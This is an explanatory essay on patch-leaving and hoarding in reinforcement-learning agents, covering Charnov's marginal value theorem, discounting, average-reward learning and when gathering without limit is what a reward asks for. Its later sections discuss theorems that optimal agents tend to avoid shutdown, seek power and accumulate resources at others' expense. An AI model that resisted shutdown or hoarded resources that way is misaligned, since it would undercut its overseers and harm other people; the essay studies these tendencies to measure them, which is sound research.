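# Foraging and patch-leaving behaviour in trained reinforcement-learning agents

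## Foraging, patches and agents trained by reward

Patch foraging is gathering food or any other resource from separate places that each yield less the longer a forager works them. A berry picker, for example, picks quickly at a fresh bush because the ripe fruit hangs in front, but after a while has to reach past thorns for single berries. Another full bush is further down the path, but the picker gathers nothing while walking to it. The picker has to decide when the current bush has become poor enough to leave.

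Biologists call each such place a patch. The travel time is the unproductive time between one patch and the next, and the leaving time is how long the forager stays in a patch. In a simulation, both are counted in steps. Ecologists have studied the leaving decision since the 1970s, and more recently researchers have set the same task for software agents that learn from reward. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) was the first to do so with agents built on deep neural networks. The task also bears on the AI safety question of whether a trained system takes what is worth taking and moves on, or keeps gathering for no return.

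The standard answer to the berry picker's problem is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov developed in 1973 and published in 1976. A forager maximises its long-run rate of intake by leaving a patch when the patch's current yield falls to the average rate for the environment, including travel time. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, gives the example of a hummingbird at a flower. The bird gets nectar quickly at first, then more slowly as it drains the supply, and eventually it does better by flying to a fresh flower.

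To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a bush gives 20 berries in the first minute, then 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the next bush is two minutes' walk away. A picker who stays three minutes at each bush collects 48 berries every five minutes, or 9.6 a minute. Staying a fourth minute would add only 8 berries, which is below that average and would lower it to 9.3. Leaving after two minutes would give up a minute worth 12 berries and lower the average to 9.0. If the next bush were six minutes away, staying a fourth minute would instead raise the average from 5.3 to 5.6, the best the picker could do.

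A forager should therefore stay longer in a patch when patches are far apart and leave sooner when the surroundings are rich. Pyke reports that birds in Oxford University aviaries did both in experiments in the 1970s, and that their average times were close to the predictions once researchers accounted for the energy used in moving. Over its fifty years, foraging theory has predicted the direction of such changes better than exact numbers.

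The theorem is also an idealisation. Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, describe it as explaining why evolution would favour a certain leaving time, which leaves open how an animal arrives at it. Models of this kind often assume a simple, unchanging environment that the forager knows from the outset. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, work out the best strategies when such assumptions fail. If patches never run down, the forager should find the richest one and stay there. If it will keep returning to partly used patches until the whole area is bare, it finishes soonest by emptying each patch before moving on. Whether emptying a patch is the best policy or a waste of time therefore depends on the environment.

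### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, which in foraging research is nearly always a simulated world. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a small image of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The task's designers write the rule that sets the reward. A foraging task might give one point per berry, or give points for each step the agent spends inside a patch, with fewer points per step as the patch runs down. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, after which the world resets and the agent begins again.

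An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers' intentions shape the policy only through the reward and the situations the agent meets. After training, the network can keep choosing actions without receiving any reward. An agent can therefore keep doing what used to earn reward in a place where it now earns nothing, and several of the harder cases of over-collection depend on this.

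Agents usually learn to maximise a sum of future rewards in which distant ones count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to the agent now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then plans as if it had about 100 steps left, and one with γ = 0.95 as if it had about 20. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so if walking gives no reward, the agent will never leave a bush that still has a berry on it.

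Average-reward learning, an alternative to discounted training for tasks that never end, maximises long-run reward per step, which is the quantity in Charnov's theorem. Discounted training optimises a slightly different objective, which may explain a gap between a discounted agent's behaviour and the theorem's predictions.

Agents also differ in what they learn. A model-free agent learns what to do directly from reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict its environment, and some designs use those predictions to simulate possible futures before acting. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this difference should matter a good deal in patch foraging, since leaving at the right time depends on anticipating how the patch will run down. The task is hard for a model-free agent because staying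 gives some reward immediately, while leaving gives none until the agent reaches the next patch. The agent must therefore try leaving many times, at many stages of depletion, before the benefit of a well-timed departure becomes clear. Wispinski and colleagues add that the rule compares the patch's current yield with the overall average, two rates on very different timescales, and that model-free learning can have trouble representing both.

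### Three outcomes in a log of behaviour

Field biologists have to reconstruct what an animal did. Kilpatrick and colleagues list the usual measurements: time spent in each patch, travel time, amount eaten and movement between patches. With a simulated agent, the researcher can record everything at each step, including the reward and how much the agent is holding. Three kinds of outcome are worth looking for in such a log.

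An agent that leaves at the marginal value departs when the patch's current yield has fallen to the average rate of the environment. In the log, the yield on the last step in each patch is close to the average reward per step, counting travel steps. One match could be luck. A stronger sign is that the agent stays longer in each patch, by about the amount that theory predicts, when the researcher moves the patches farther apart.

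Hoarding means collecting or holding more of a resource than can raise the agent's reward. To detect it, a researcher needs a record of how much the agent holds over time and must know the amount at which reward stops rising. For example, if an agent earns reward only for its first ten berries, it is hoarding when its berry count climbs past ten while total reward stays flat. Training discourages surplus collecting only when it reduces reward, for instance by taking up time the agent could have spent on another rewarded task. In that case, further training should tend to remove it.

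Open-ended accumulation is gathering that continues with no level at which the agent stops, whether or not the reward calls for continuing. Such an agent collects at much the same pace with a thousand units in store as with ten, and a longer episode yields a larger store. A finite log can only rule out a stopping level within the range the researcher tested, so an experiment whose episodes end early provides little evidence either way.

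These outcomes can overlap. An agent that earns a point for every berry, without limit, may leave each bush at the optimal time by Charnov's standard and still never stop picking berries. It is then both an optimal forager and an open-ended accumulator, but it is not hoarding, because every berry still raises its reward.

Overstaying means leaving a patch later than the stated optimum, which lowers intake. In the example of bushes two minutes apart, a picker who stays the full five minutes at each strips every bush and collects 60 berries every seven minutes, or about 514 an hour. A picker who leaves after three minutes collects 576 an hour. Someone who wanted as many berries as possible would therefore leave earlier, even though stripping every bush looks greedier. Overstaying is also separate from hoarding, which concerns the size of the store rather than the timing of departures, and an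 agent can do either without the other.

Animals often stay in a patch longer than would maximise their food intake. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* reports this in rats and notes that earlier studies found it in a range of species. The researchers think there are probably several causes, the most general being that rats attend to more than food, including predators, other rats, the effort of moving and what they can learn about their surroundings. Uncertainty alone can also cause overstaying. Kilpatrick and colleagues show that even an ideal forager, if it is very unsure how much food a patch holds, will tend to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too soon. For trained agents, Wispinski and colleagues point to discounting, which reduces the value of the reward at the end of a journey and so favours staying. None of these explanations involves an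 appetite for more than the forager can use. A report that an agent "over-harvested" should therefore not be treated as evidence of hoarding without a record of what the agent held and what it was rewarded for.

### Why use foraging to study resource seeking

Much of the worry about resource seeking in AI rests on theoretical argument. One argument is that agents with many different goals will tend to keep their options open, and so will avoid being shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a version from Turner and colleagues, who also conjectured that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The paper notes that they gave no extended argument for this step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. The conjecture is also about optimal policies, and a trained network's policy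 may be far from optimal.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more cautiously that resources help with some objectives in some environments. If gaining new options takes no time or resources and leaves the old ones intact, the best result an agent could achieve cannot get worse. But it may not improve, and a learned policy may not use the options it has. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke reactions that reduce the benefit. The paper's claim is surely right, but the size of the effect still has to be measured case by case.

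Foraging tasks allow that measurement because the best behaviour can often be calculated. Researchers can subtract the optimal leaving time from the observed one to get the difference in steps. Similarly, they can compare an agent's stock with the amount beyond which the reward rule gives nothing more. Most settings where people discuss greedy or power-seeking machines have no such baseline, so people judge "too much" by impression.

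A further advantage of studying software rather than animals is that the designers wrote down what training rewarded, so researchers don't have to guess. Biologists assume that evolution has shaped foraging to serve survival and reproduction, but Pyke explains that they can rarely measure this directly, so they choose a stand-in such as the net rate of energy intake. That stand-in may be wrong for an animal that cannot feed at night or in winter, which may instead need enough energy to last until feeding resumes. A model based on avoiding starvation can give different predictions from one based on the rate of intake.

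A researcher who knows the reward rule still has to work out how large a reserve is worth keeping before calling any of it surplus. If an agent earns reward for each step it stays alive and food sometimes runs out, a store that looks excessive when food is plentiful may keep the agent alive through a shortage. Such a store raises the agent's expected reward, so it is not hoarding.

An agent may gather a clear surplus because it was rewarded for doing so, or because it learned to gather more than it was rewarded for. Suppose two agents each finish an episode with a thousand coins. The first earned a point for every coin, so it did what it was rewarded for, and anyone who dislikes the result should change the reward. The second earned points only for the first ten coins but learned to keep gathering. Perhaps no training episode contained more than ten coins, so taking ten and taking every coin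 earned the same reward, and training could not distinguish between them. Here the reward was already right, and the fault lay in the range of situations the agent trained on.

Each experiment therefore raises the question of whether the agent was rewarded for the surplus or learned it in addition to the behaviour that was rewarded. Watching the agent in its training world often won't show which. To test the second agent, the researcher would have to build a world with an eleventh coin.

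## The best time to leave a patch, with and without discounting

The best time to leave a patch depends on what the agent is maximising, so a researcher has to know this to judge whether the agent overstayed. Charnov's theorem gives the best time for a forager that maximises its long-run intake rate. For most trained agents, which discount future rewards, the best time is later, in some cases by hundreds of steps.

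### The theorem for one kind of patch

Suppose all patches are alike and every trip between them takes τ steps. Write n for the number of steps the forager spends in a patch, r(n) for the patch's yield after n steps, and G(n) for the total the forager has gathered there by then. A full cycle of one visit and one trip takes n + τ steps and brings in G(n), so the long-run intake rate is

R(n) = G(n) / (n + τ)

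A longer stay increases both the top and the bottom of this fraction. To find the n that makes it largest, treat time as continuous and take the derivative. The derivative of G(n) is r(n), because the yield is the speed at which the total grows, so the quotient rule gives

R′(n) = [r(n)·(n + τ) − G(n)] / (n + τ)²

At the best n this is zero. The expression in square brackets must then be zero, which rearranges to

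r(n) = G(n) / (n + τ)

The left side is the patch's current yield and the right side is the average rate over the whole cycle, including the trip, so the equation is Charnov's rule. If the yield falls steadily, the two sides can be equal only once, so there is only one best time to leave.

*How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) finds the same answer graphically, by plotting the total gathered against time in the patch. A straight line drawn from τ steps to the left of the origin, tangent to the curve, touches it at the best leaving time, and the line's slope is the best intake rate. Fonseca and colleagues require only that the curve starts at zero, rises at first and eventually flattens, so the rate of gain in a patch could increase for a while before it falls.

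Moving the patches farther apart shifts the start of the line to the left, and the line then touches the curve later, so longer trips call for longer stays. Calcagno and colleagues prove, however, that when all patches are alike, multiplying every yield by the same number does not change the best leaving time, because both sides of the equation grow by the same factor. Wispinski and colleagues start each fresh patch at a reward of 1/30 per step, and Fonseca and colleagues start theirs at 30, with the same rate of decay. For equal travel times, the best leaving time is the same in both worlds, although the rewards in the second are 900 times as large.

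When patches differ, the right side of the equation becomes the average gain per visit divided by the average cycle length, with both averages taken over all kinds of patch. The forager should leave each patch when its yield falls to this rate, and should immediately leave any patch whose yield starts below it. Improving one kind of patch raises the rate, which shortens the best stay in all the others.

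### What the theorem assumes

The derivation compares the patch's current yield with a single average for the whole environment, so the forager has to know both. The current yield is easy to know if it falls along a smooth and familiar curve. The cycle also has to repeat forever, with a full patch always τ steps away.

Random variation in yields is a fairly mild problem by itself. If yields fluctuate around a curve that the forager knows, it can apply the rule to the expected yield, and one unlucky step is no reason to leave. The problem is harder when the forager has to infer how good the patch is. Kilpatrick and colleagues model food that appears at random times, at a rate that drops by a fixed amount with each item the forager finds. If all patches start at the same rate, the forager can work out the current rate by counting its finds. For example, if the rate starts at ten items a minute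 and drops by one item a minute with each find, it is four items a minute after six finds, however long they took.

If some patches start rich and others poor, a find raises the estimate by suggesting that the patch is rich, but also lowers it by depleting the patch. A long gap without food suggests a poor patch. An ideal forager therefore spends the first part of a visit working out what kind of patch it is in, and only later can it count down as before. Over a wide range of conditions, it should still leave when the current rate matches the environment's average. But it may estimate the current rate poorly, which is why even an ideal forager stays too long in poor patches. A forager that is new to the environment also has to learn the average, and learning algorithms differ in how well they do this.

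The assumption of endless repetition fails in any simulation with episodes. An agent with fewer than τ steps left should stay in its patch, however little it yields, because it could not reach another in time. This matters little in long episodes. Wispinski and colleagues used episodes of 3,600 steps, enough for about 24 cycles in the worked example below, and excluded from their analysis any visit still in progress when the episode ended.

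Patches that refill depart further from the theorem's assumptions. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior* (Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck, 2021), 60 people sailed a simulated pirate ship between the same three islands, where buried treasure grew back at different speeds. In some rounds the players chose their next island, and in others the game chose at random. Players left an island when their last dig had brought in 48.8 coins on average if they could choose, compared with 44.4 if they could not. The theorem predicts a change in this direction because being able to choose raised the average reward. But the model that best explained the players' decisions also used the likely contents of the other islands, so the average reward rate alone is not enough to determine when a forager should leave if it will return to the same few patches.

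Wispinski and colleagues avoid this complication even though their world has only two patches. As soon as the agent enters one patch, the other refills completely, so there is always a full patch at the same distance, as the theorem requires.

### The rule for an agent that discounts

Even when a simulated world satisfies all these assumptions, the agent's problem differs from the theorem's if the agent discounts future rewards. For such an agent, a reward t steps away is worth γ^t of its full amount, or e^(−δt), where δ = −ln γ is the discount rate. When γ is close to 1, δ is approximately the fraction of value that a reward loses per step of delay. For γ = 0.99, it is about 0.01, or 1% per step.

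Let V be the discounted value, at the moment of arrival, of a fresh patch and everything that comes after it. The agent collects some discounted total D(n) during the visit, and n + τ steps after arriving it is at the edge of another fresh patch, in the same position as before. So

V = D(n) + e^(−δ(n + τ))·V

and therefore

V = D(n) / (1 − e^(−δ(n + τ)))

Now consider an agent that is about to leave. The next fresh patch is τ steps away, which makes it worth e^(−δτ)·V at present. Staying a little longer postpones that value, and each step of postponement costs a fraction δ of it. In return the agent gets the current yield. It should leave when the gain from staying has fallen to the cost of the delay:

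r(n) = δ·e^(−δτ)·V

Setting the derivative of V with respect to n to zero gives the same equation. V also depends on the leaving time, so the agent's best policy is the n that satisfies both equations.

The rule becomes Charnov's as γ approaches 1. δ then approaches 0, so e^(−δτ) approaches 1 and the discounted total D(n) approaches the plain total G(n). For small δ, 1 − e^(−δ(n + τ)) is close to δ·(n + τ), so V is close to G(n) / [δ·(n + τ)] and δV is close to G(n) / (n + τ), the average rate. *R-learning in actor-critic model offers a biologically relevant mechanism for sequential decision-making* (Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues, 2020) proves the same limit for a forager when switching patches carries a penalty.

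For any γ below 1, an agent following the discounted rule leaves later. The quantity δ·e^(−δτ)·V is a weighted average of all the rewards after departure, with more weight on the earlier steps. The earliest steps are the trip, which brings no reward, so the weighted average is lower than the ordinary one. The patch therefore has to run down further before leaving is worthwhile.

Wispinski and colleagues found the discounted optimum by simulation. At each stage of depletion, they compared the total discounted reward over the next 5,000 steps from leaving immediately with the total from staying one more step and then leaving. The optimum was the stage at which the two totals were equal. On average, their trained agents left at about this optimum, but later than Charnov's optimum.

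### A worked example

In the patches that Wispinski and colleagues built, the yield falls in proportion to e^(−0.01n), or about 1% a step. Their trained agents took an average of 57.7 steps to travel between patches. These two values are enough to solve both rules for the best leaving time. The results below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the original experiment.

Take the yield of a fresh patch as 1 per step. Without discounting, the total gathered is G(n) = (1 − e^(−0.01n)) / 0.01, and the theorem reduces to

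e^(0.01n) = 1 + 0.01·(n + 57.7)

which holds at n = 91.2. With discounting, the total for one visit is D(n) = (1 − e^(−(0.01 + δ)n)) / (0.01 + δ). At γ = 0.99, for instance, arriving at a fresh patch turns out to be worth V = 54.5. The trip reduces this to 30.5 at the moment of departure, and each step of delay costs 1.005% of that, or 0.307. The patch's yield falls to 0.307 after 118 steps.

| Discount factor | Best leaving time | Yield at departure, relative to a fresh patch | Share of the patch's contents taken | Long-run intake, relative to the best possible |
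|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 steps | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 93 steps | 39% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 118 steps | 31% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 617 steps | 0.2% | 99.8% | 37% |

The four leaving times are the same for an agent that moves in whole steps. Fonseca and colleagues gave two of their agents discount factors of 0.997 and 0.995. With these patches and this trip, the best leaving times for those factors would be 98 and 103 steps, respectively.

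The last row is extreme because the trip is long compared with how far ahead the agent plans. At γ = 0.9, a reward 57.7 steps away is worth 0.2% of its full amount, so staying is better than leaving at almost any yield in the current patch. A shorter trip narrows the gap. With patches 10 steps apart, the same agent should stay 114 steps, compared with 42 under the theorem.

The γ = 0.9 agent nearly empties each patch before leaving because it gives too little weight to the next one. It stays more than 500 steps longer than is optimal under Charnov's marginal value theorem, and gathers barely a third of what it could over the long run. Its behaviour is still optimal for the discounted objective it was trained on.

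In the row for γ = 0.99, leaving 27 steps late reduces long-run intake by only 2%, because the intake rate changes very little around its peak. Two agents can therefore get almost the same score even if their leaving times clearly differ. This also means that a learner gets only a weak signal to correct a moderate error. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent follows the rule should therefore record when it leaves as well as its score.

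### Learning the average rate

Average-reward learning removes the mismatch by removing the discount. The basic model-free method is R-learning, which Anton Schwartz published in 1993. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each situation s. It also keeps a single number ρ, its running estimate of reward per step. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe the two updates that it makes after each action. If the action brought a reward r and led to a new situation s′, the agent first corrects the table:

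Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r − ρ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a small learning rate, and max Q(s′, ·) is the estimated value of the best action available in the new situation. The square brackets contain the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one. A discounted learner would multiply max Q(s′, ·) by γ and not subtract ρ.

The second update adjusts ρ, with its own learning rate β:

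ρ ← ρ + β·[r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·) − ρ]

The agent makes this update only after taking the action it currently rates best, because actions tried at random would distort its estimate of what its policy earns.

Subtracting ρ compares each step's reward with the average reward per step. Let L be the value of leaving the patch, which is the same however depleted the patch is, because the agent is going to a fresh one. Staying one more step and then leaving is worth r(n) − ρ + L, which is more than L as long as r(n) is greater than ρ. The agent should therefore leave when the yield has fallen to ρ. Once ρ has settled at the true average for the best policy, this is the threshold in Charnov's theorem.

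In the worked example, ρ settles at 0.402. Subtracting ρ for each step takes away 23.2 over the 57.7-step trip and 36.6 over the 91 steps in the patch. The agent gathers 59.8 in the patch, which leaves a surplus of 23.2 from the visit, equal to the amount subtracted for the trip. If ρ were lower, the whole cycle would have a positive net reward, and the update would raise ρ until the net reward fell to zero.

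An agent can also estimate ρ more simply, by moving its estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new reward. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* uses this kind of estimate and counts each step of travel as a reward of zero. Longer trips add more zeros and lower ρ, so the agent stays longer in each patch when patches are far apart, without having to measure the distance between them.

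The leaving time also depends on how far back the agent's estimate of average reward reaches. Shuvaev and colleagues used a version of R-learning that gives older rewards progressively less weight in the average. Its leaving rule is the same as the theorem's when the memory is very long. With a shorter memory, the average drops along with the current patch's yield, so the yield has to fall further to reach the average. An agent using average-reward learning can therefore overstay too, because recent poor rewards make the rest of the environment seem poorer than it is.

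The evidence for a short memory of past rewards comes from thirsty mice that ran between two water ports. Each drop at a port was 80% of the size of the one before, and switching ports restored the full size. In one version, the first drop after a switch was randomly 6, 12 or 18 microlitres. The mice left at a larger drop size after a large first drop, although under the marginal value theorem they should leave at the same size whatever the first drop was, because the environment's average reward rate had not changed. A neural network trained by R-learning did the same as the mice, but one trained on discounted reward did not. In a fit to the choices of seven mice, each reward counted 0.87 times as much as the one after it, which is a memory of about eight drops.

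Shuvaev and colleagues argue that forgetting makes sense in natural surroundings, where the average changes. That is plausible, but the ports in their experiment had a fixed schedule, and under such a schedule the theorem's flat average does better. So although the experiment is good evidence about how mice choose, it is weaker evidence about how an artificial agent should choose.

### Actions that take unequal times

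In the updates so far, every action takes one step. A designer may instead let an agent choose among longer courses of action, such as working a patch for 90 steps and then walking to the next. A task whose actions vary in length is a semi-Markov decision process. For an action that lasts ℓ steps, the agent has to subtract the average for all of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r − ρ·ℓ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

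SMART, an algorithm from 1999, uses this update. If one action covers a whole visit and the trip after it, then r − ρ·ℓ is G(n) − ρ·(n + τ). This is largest when r(n) equals ρ, which is the theorem's rule. Without ℓ, the agent would maximise reward per decision instead of reward per unit time, so it would stay until the patch was empty.

The estimate of ρ must also account for duration. SMART divides the total reward so far by the total time, which is the quantity in the theorem. Shtossel and colleagues point out that this estimate responds slowly when rewards and durations drift. Their alternative calculates a separate rate for each action and combines them with a modified harmonic mean. In simulations with drifting rewards, it found the better action in many cases where SMART never did. In simulated Bitcoin trading, it usually earned more when larger rewards took longer, but had no advantage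 when durations were random.

However, the harmonic mean is a poor fit for patch foraging. It gives the right average speed for two journeys of equal distance, but visits to patches can bring in unequal amounts. Suppose a forager gathers 60 berries in six minutes and then 10 in five minutes. Its overall rate is 70 berries in 11 minutes, or 6.4 a minute, but the harmonic mean of its two rates is 3.3. An agent that used the lower figure as its threshold for leaving would stay too long. If travel is a separate action with no reward, the modified mean also counts travel actions without regard to how long they last, so a trip of 1,000 steps would lower the estimate no more than a trip of ten. In the worked example, the estimate for the theorem's 91-step visit would be 0.328 for any length of trip, but the true rate with a trip of 57.7 steps is 0.402.

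Researchers have only recently proved that average-reward learning works reliably with actions of unequal length. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives full proofs for two algorithms from 2021 whose original proofs had gaps. In *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) prove that a related method converges with probability one to solutions of the equation that defines the best average rate. Their main condition is, roughly, that the agent can get from any situation that matters in the long run to any other, as a forager can if it can always walk to another patch.

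Those results guarantee that the estimates eventually become correct, but they don't establish how quickly. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, give the first result on speed for actions of this kind. They define the average rate as expected total reward divided by expected total time, as in Charnov's theorem. The expected squared error in their estimates then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates, so ten times as many rounds reduce it to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the agent keeps a finite table of situations and actions and updates every entry in each round. A foraging agent updates only the entries for what it has just done, and an agent built on a neural network has no such table, so the proof doesn't guarantee that either will reach the theorem's threshold at that speed.

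## When gathering without limit is what the reward asks for

Every version of the leaving rule, discounted or not, limits how long a forager stays in one patch but not how much it gathers in total. Charnov's equation has no term for how much the forager has already stored. In the worked example with trips of 57.7 steps, a forager that leaves every patch after exactly 91 steps gathers about 1,450 units in an episode of 3,600 steps and about 402,000 in a million steps. Good patch leaving is therefore not evidence that an agent would ever stop gathering.

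A forager with a fixed target should sometimes stay in a patch longer than the theorem recommends. The berry bushes are two minutes apart, and each gives 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 berries in successive minutes. The theorem recommends leaving after three minutes, but a picker who wants exactly 56 berries can get them in four by staying at the first bush. Leaving after three would mean a two-minute walk to pick the last eight berries, for a total of about 5.4 minutes.

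### Four rewards for the same resource

The theorem assumes that a unit is worth the same however many the forager already has. A fixed reward per unit satisfies this assumption. If an agent gets one point for each berry and loses 0.1 points for picking it, the millionth berry adds 0.9 points, just as the first did, so the optimal policy is to keep gathering without limit.

Other rewards do have a stopping point. Suppose an agent earns a point on each step when its stock is at least five units. If nothing uses up the stock, a sixth unit adds no reward. If the agent eats from the stock, it also needs a reserve for times when it can't find food. If a shortage could last L steps, the reserve should cover L steps of eating, as long as it protects more reward than the agent gives up for it. An agent that eats two units a step and may face a 30-step shortage should hold 60 units above the five-unit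 threshold, and anything beyond that is surplus.

The calculation changes if shortages have no maximum length. Suppose an agent eats one unit a step and earns a point on each step when it has food. One shortage is coming. After each step, the shortage has a 90% chance of continuing, and any food left when it ends spoils. The agent will need the k-th unit of its reserve with probability 0.9^(k−1). If gathering a unit deducts 0.1 points, the agent should store 22 units. If gathering deducted nothing, one more unit would always raise the expected reward slightly, so no finite reserve would be best.

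With diminishing rewards, each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the stock, minus a penalty of 0.1 for each unit gathered, then at a stock of S another unit adds about 1/S before the penalty. Gathering should therefore stop at 10 units, where 1/S = 0.1. The tenth unit adds 0.105, which is more than the penalty, and the eleventh adds 0.095, which is less. Without the penalty, gathering more would always increase the reward, because the logarithm never stops rising.

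The stopping point also depends on how often the agent receives the reward. If the agent is rewarded with the logarithm of its stock on each of 100 steps, but the penalty for gathering applies only once, the stopping point rises from 10 units to 1,000. The same happens in an endless task with γ = 0.99, where the discount weights sum to 100. A designer who chose a logarithm to limit gathering could therefore get an agent that stores a hundred times as much as expected.

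A reward may depend on a goal that needs a set number of units, such as a bridge that takes ten planks. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would only delay the milk. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to gather extra. If each plank has a 20% chance of being rotten and the bridge-building agent can't tell which are sound, its chance of finishing the bridge is 11% with ten planks, 94% with 15 and 99.9% with 20.

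The table shows the best stock for each reward at three gathering costs, ignoring the time that gathering takes. The bridge is worth ten points.

| Reward | Cost 0.1 per unit | Cost 0.01 per unit | No cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per unit | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| One point per step with food, one shortage of uncertain length | 22 | 44 | no limit |
| Logarithm of the stock, received once | 10 | 100 | no limit |
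| A bridge needing ten planks, all sound | 10 | 10 | 10 or more |
| A bridge needing ten planks, a fifth of them rotten | 17 | 20 | no limit |

Where the table shows "no limit", every extra unit raises the expected reward. Where it shows "10 or more", extra planks neither raise nor lower the reward. An agent that collects them is hoarding, but training would not discourage it. A satiation reward, which gives nothing once a need is met, can also fail to discourage hoarding if gathering does not reduce the reward.

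One response is to build an agent that accepts any plan above a set standard rather than looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that it would make a powerful system safe, since one way to meet the standard is to build a second agent that maximises.

### Spoilage, carrying limits, danger and episode length

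Spoilage can raise or lower the stopping point. An agent that eats one unit a step needs 30 units to survive a 30-step shortage if nothing spoils, but about 73 if 5% of the store spoils on each step. But spoilage also makes each stored unit less likely to be eaten, so the unit may no longer be worth gathering.

Spoilage can also hide endless gathering. The forager in the worked example averages 0.402 units a step. If 1% of its store spoiled on each step, the store would level off at around 40 units, even though the forager never stopped gathering. A researcher who logged only the size of the store might conclude that the forager was sated.

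Animals that store food face similar trade-offs. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* notes that stored food may spoil, be stolen or be forgotten. According to *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, black-capped chickadees store more as the days get shorter, building up reserves before winter. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* reports that red squirrels keep storing even in years when seeds are plentiful. Biologists call all of this hoarding, using the word more broadly than it is used here.

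An agent that cannot empty its bag stops gathering when it reaches its carrying limit, whatever the reward. If it starts gathering again when the researcher raises the limit, the limit had stopped it.

Danger gives an agent reason to stop gathering only if it has something to lose besides further gathering. Suppose an agent earns points for staying alive and expects 100 more. A trip with a 1% chance of death reduces that total by one point on average, so the agent should stay at home unless the food is worth more than that. An agent that earns points only for gathering gets none by staying at home, so it has no reason to stop, though it should prefer safer patches.

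If an agent gets a fixed reward for each unit it gathers, doubling the length of a long episode roughly doubles the total gathered. If the reward is for survival, a reserve is useful only up to the amount the agent can eat before the episode ends. An agent that eats one unit a step and has 12 steps left can use at most 12 units, so its store should run down towards the end. If it doesn't, the agent may be hoarding, or it may have no way to tell how much time is left.

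### Theorems about keeping options open

These calculations all start from a known reward. Several theorems instead address what optimal agents would do under a wide range of rewards, and researchers often cite them as reasons to expect AI systems to accumulate resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe of separate regions, where an agent can use resources from one region to act in another. Having more resources never removes an option. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, but can make a net gain of resources there and use them to get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. They prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. If the agent cares slightly about the region, it still takes them when the improvement elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

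In their example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit. It destroys all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, provided the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. This condition ensures that the agent can use all the energy it gathers. If there were only five 0s to flip, five units would be enough, and stopping there would be as good as continuing.

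*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of situations, or states, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The paper examines what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose an agent that maximises average reward can either shut down for good or settle in one of three rooms, and these four end states all have different rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other three quarters. More generally, the paper proves that, under certain conditions on how the two sets of options overlap, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal in at least as many arrangements as the second.

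Resource accumulation appears only in the conjecture described earlier, not in the theorems. To apply the counting method to a stock, suppose an agent can settle at any level from 0 to 100 berries, and shuffle 101 different rewards among those levels. The best level is above 10 in 89% of arrangements, which seems to support the conjecture, but it is 100 in only 1% of them, so the optimal agent nearly always stops before it has taken everything.

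Gathering can also close off options. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would reduce what the robot can do later. Emptying a patch that never refills also reduces what an agent can do later. Stored berries add options only if the agent can use them to reach something it otherwise couldn't.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

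*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the gap between optimal and trained policies. It shows that the tendency to seek power holds even for agents that don't choose optimally, as long as swapping the values of outcomes can redirect their choices. This is true of any procedure that decides by expected utility.

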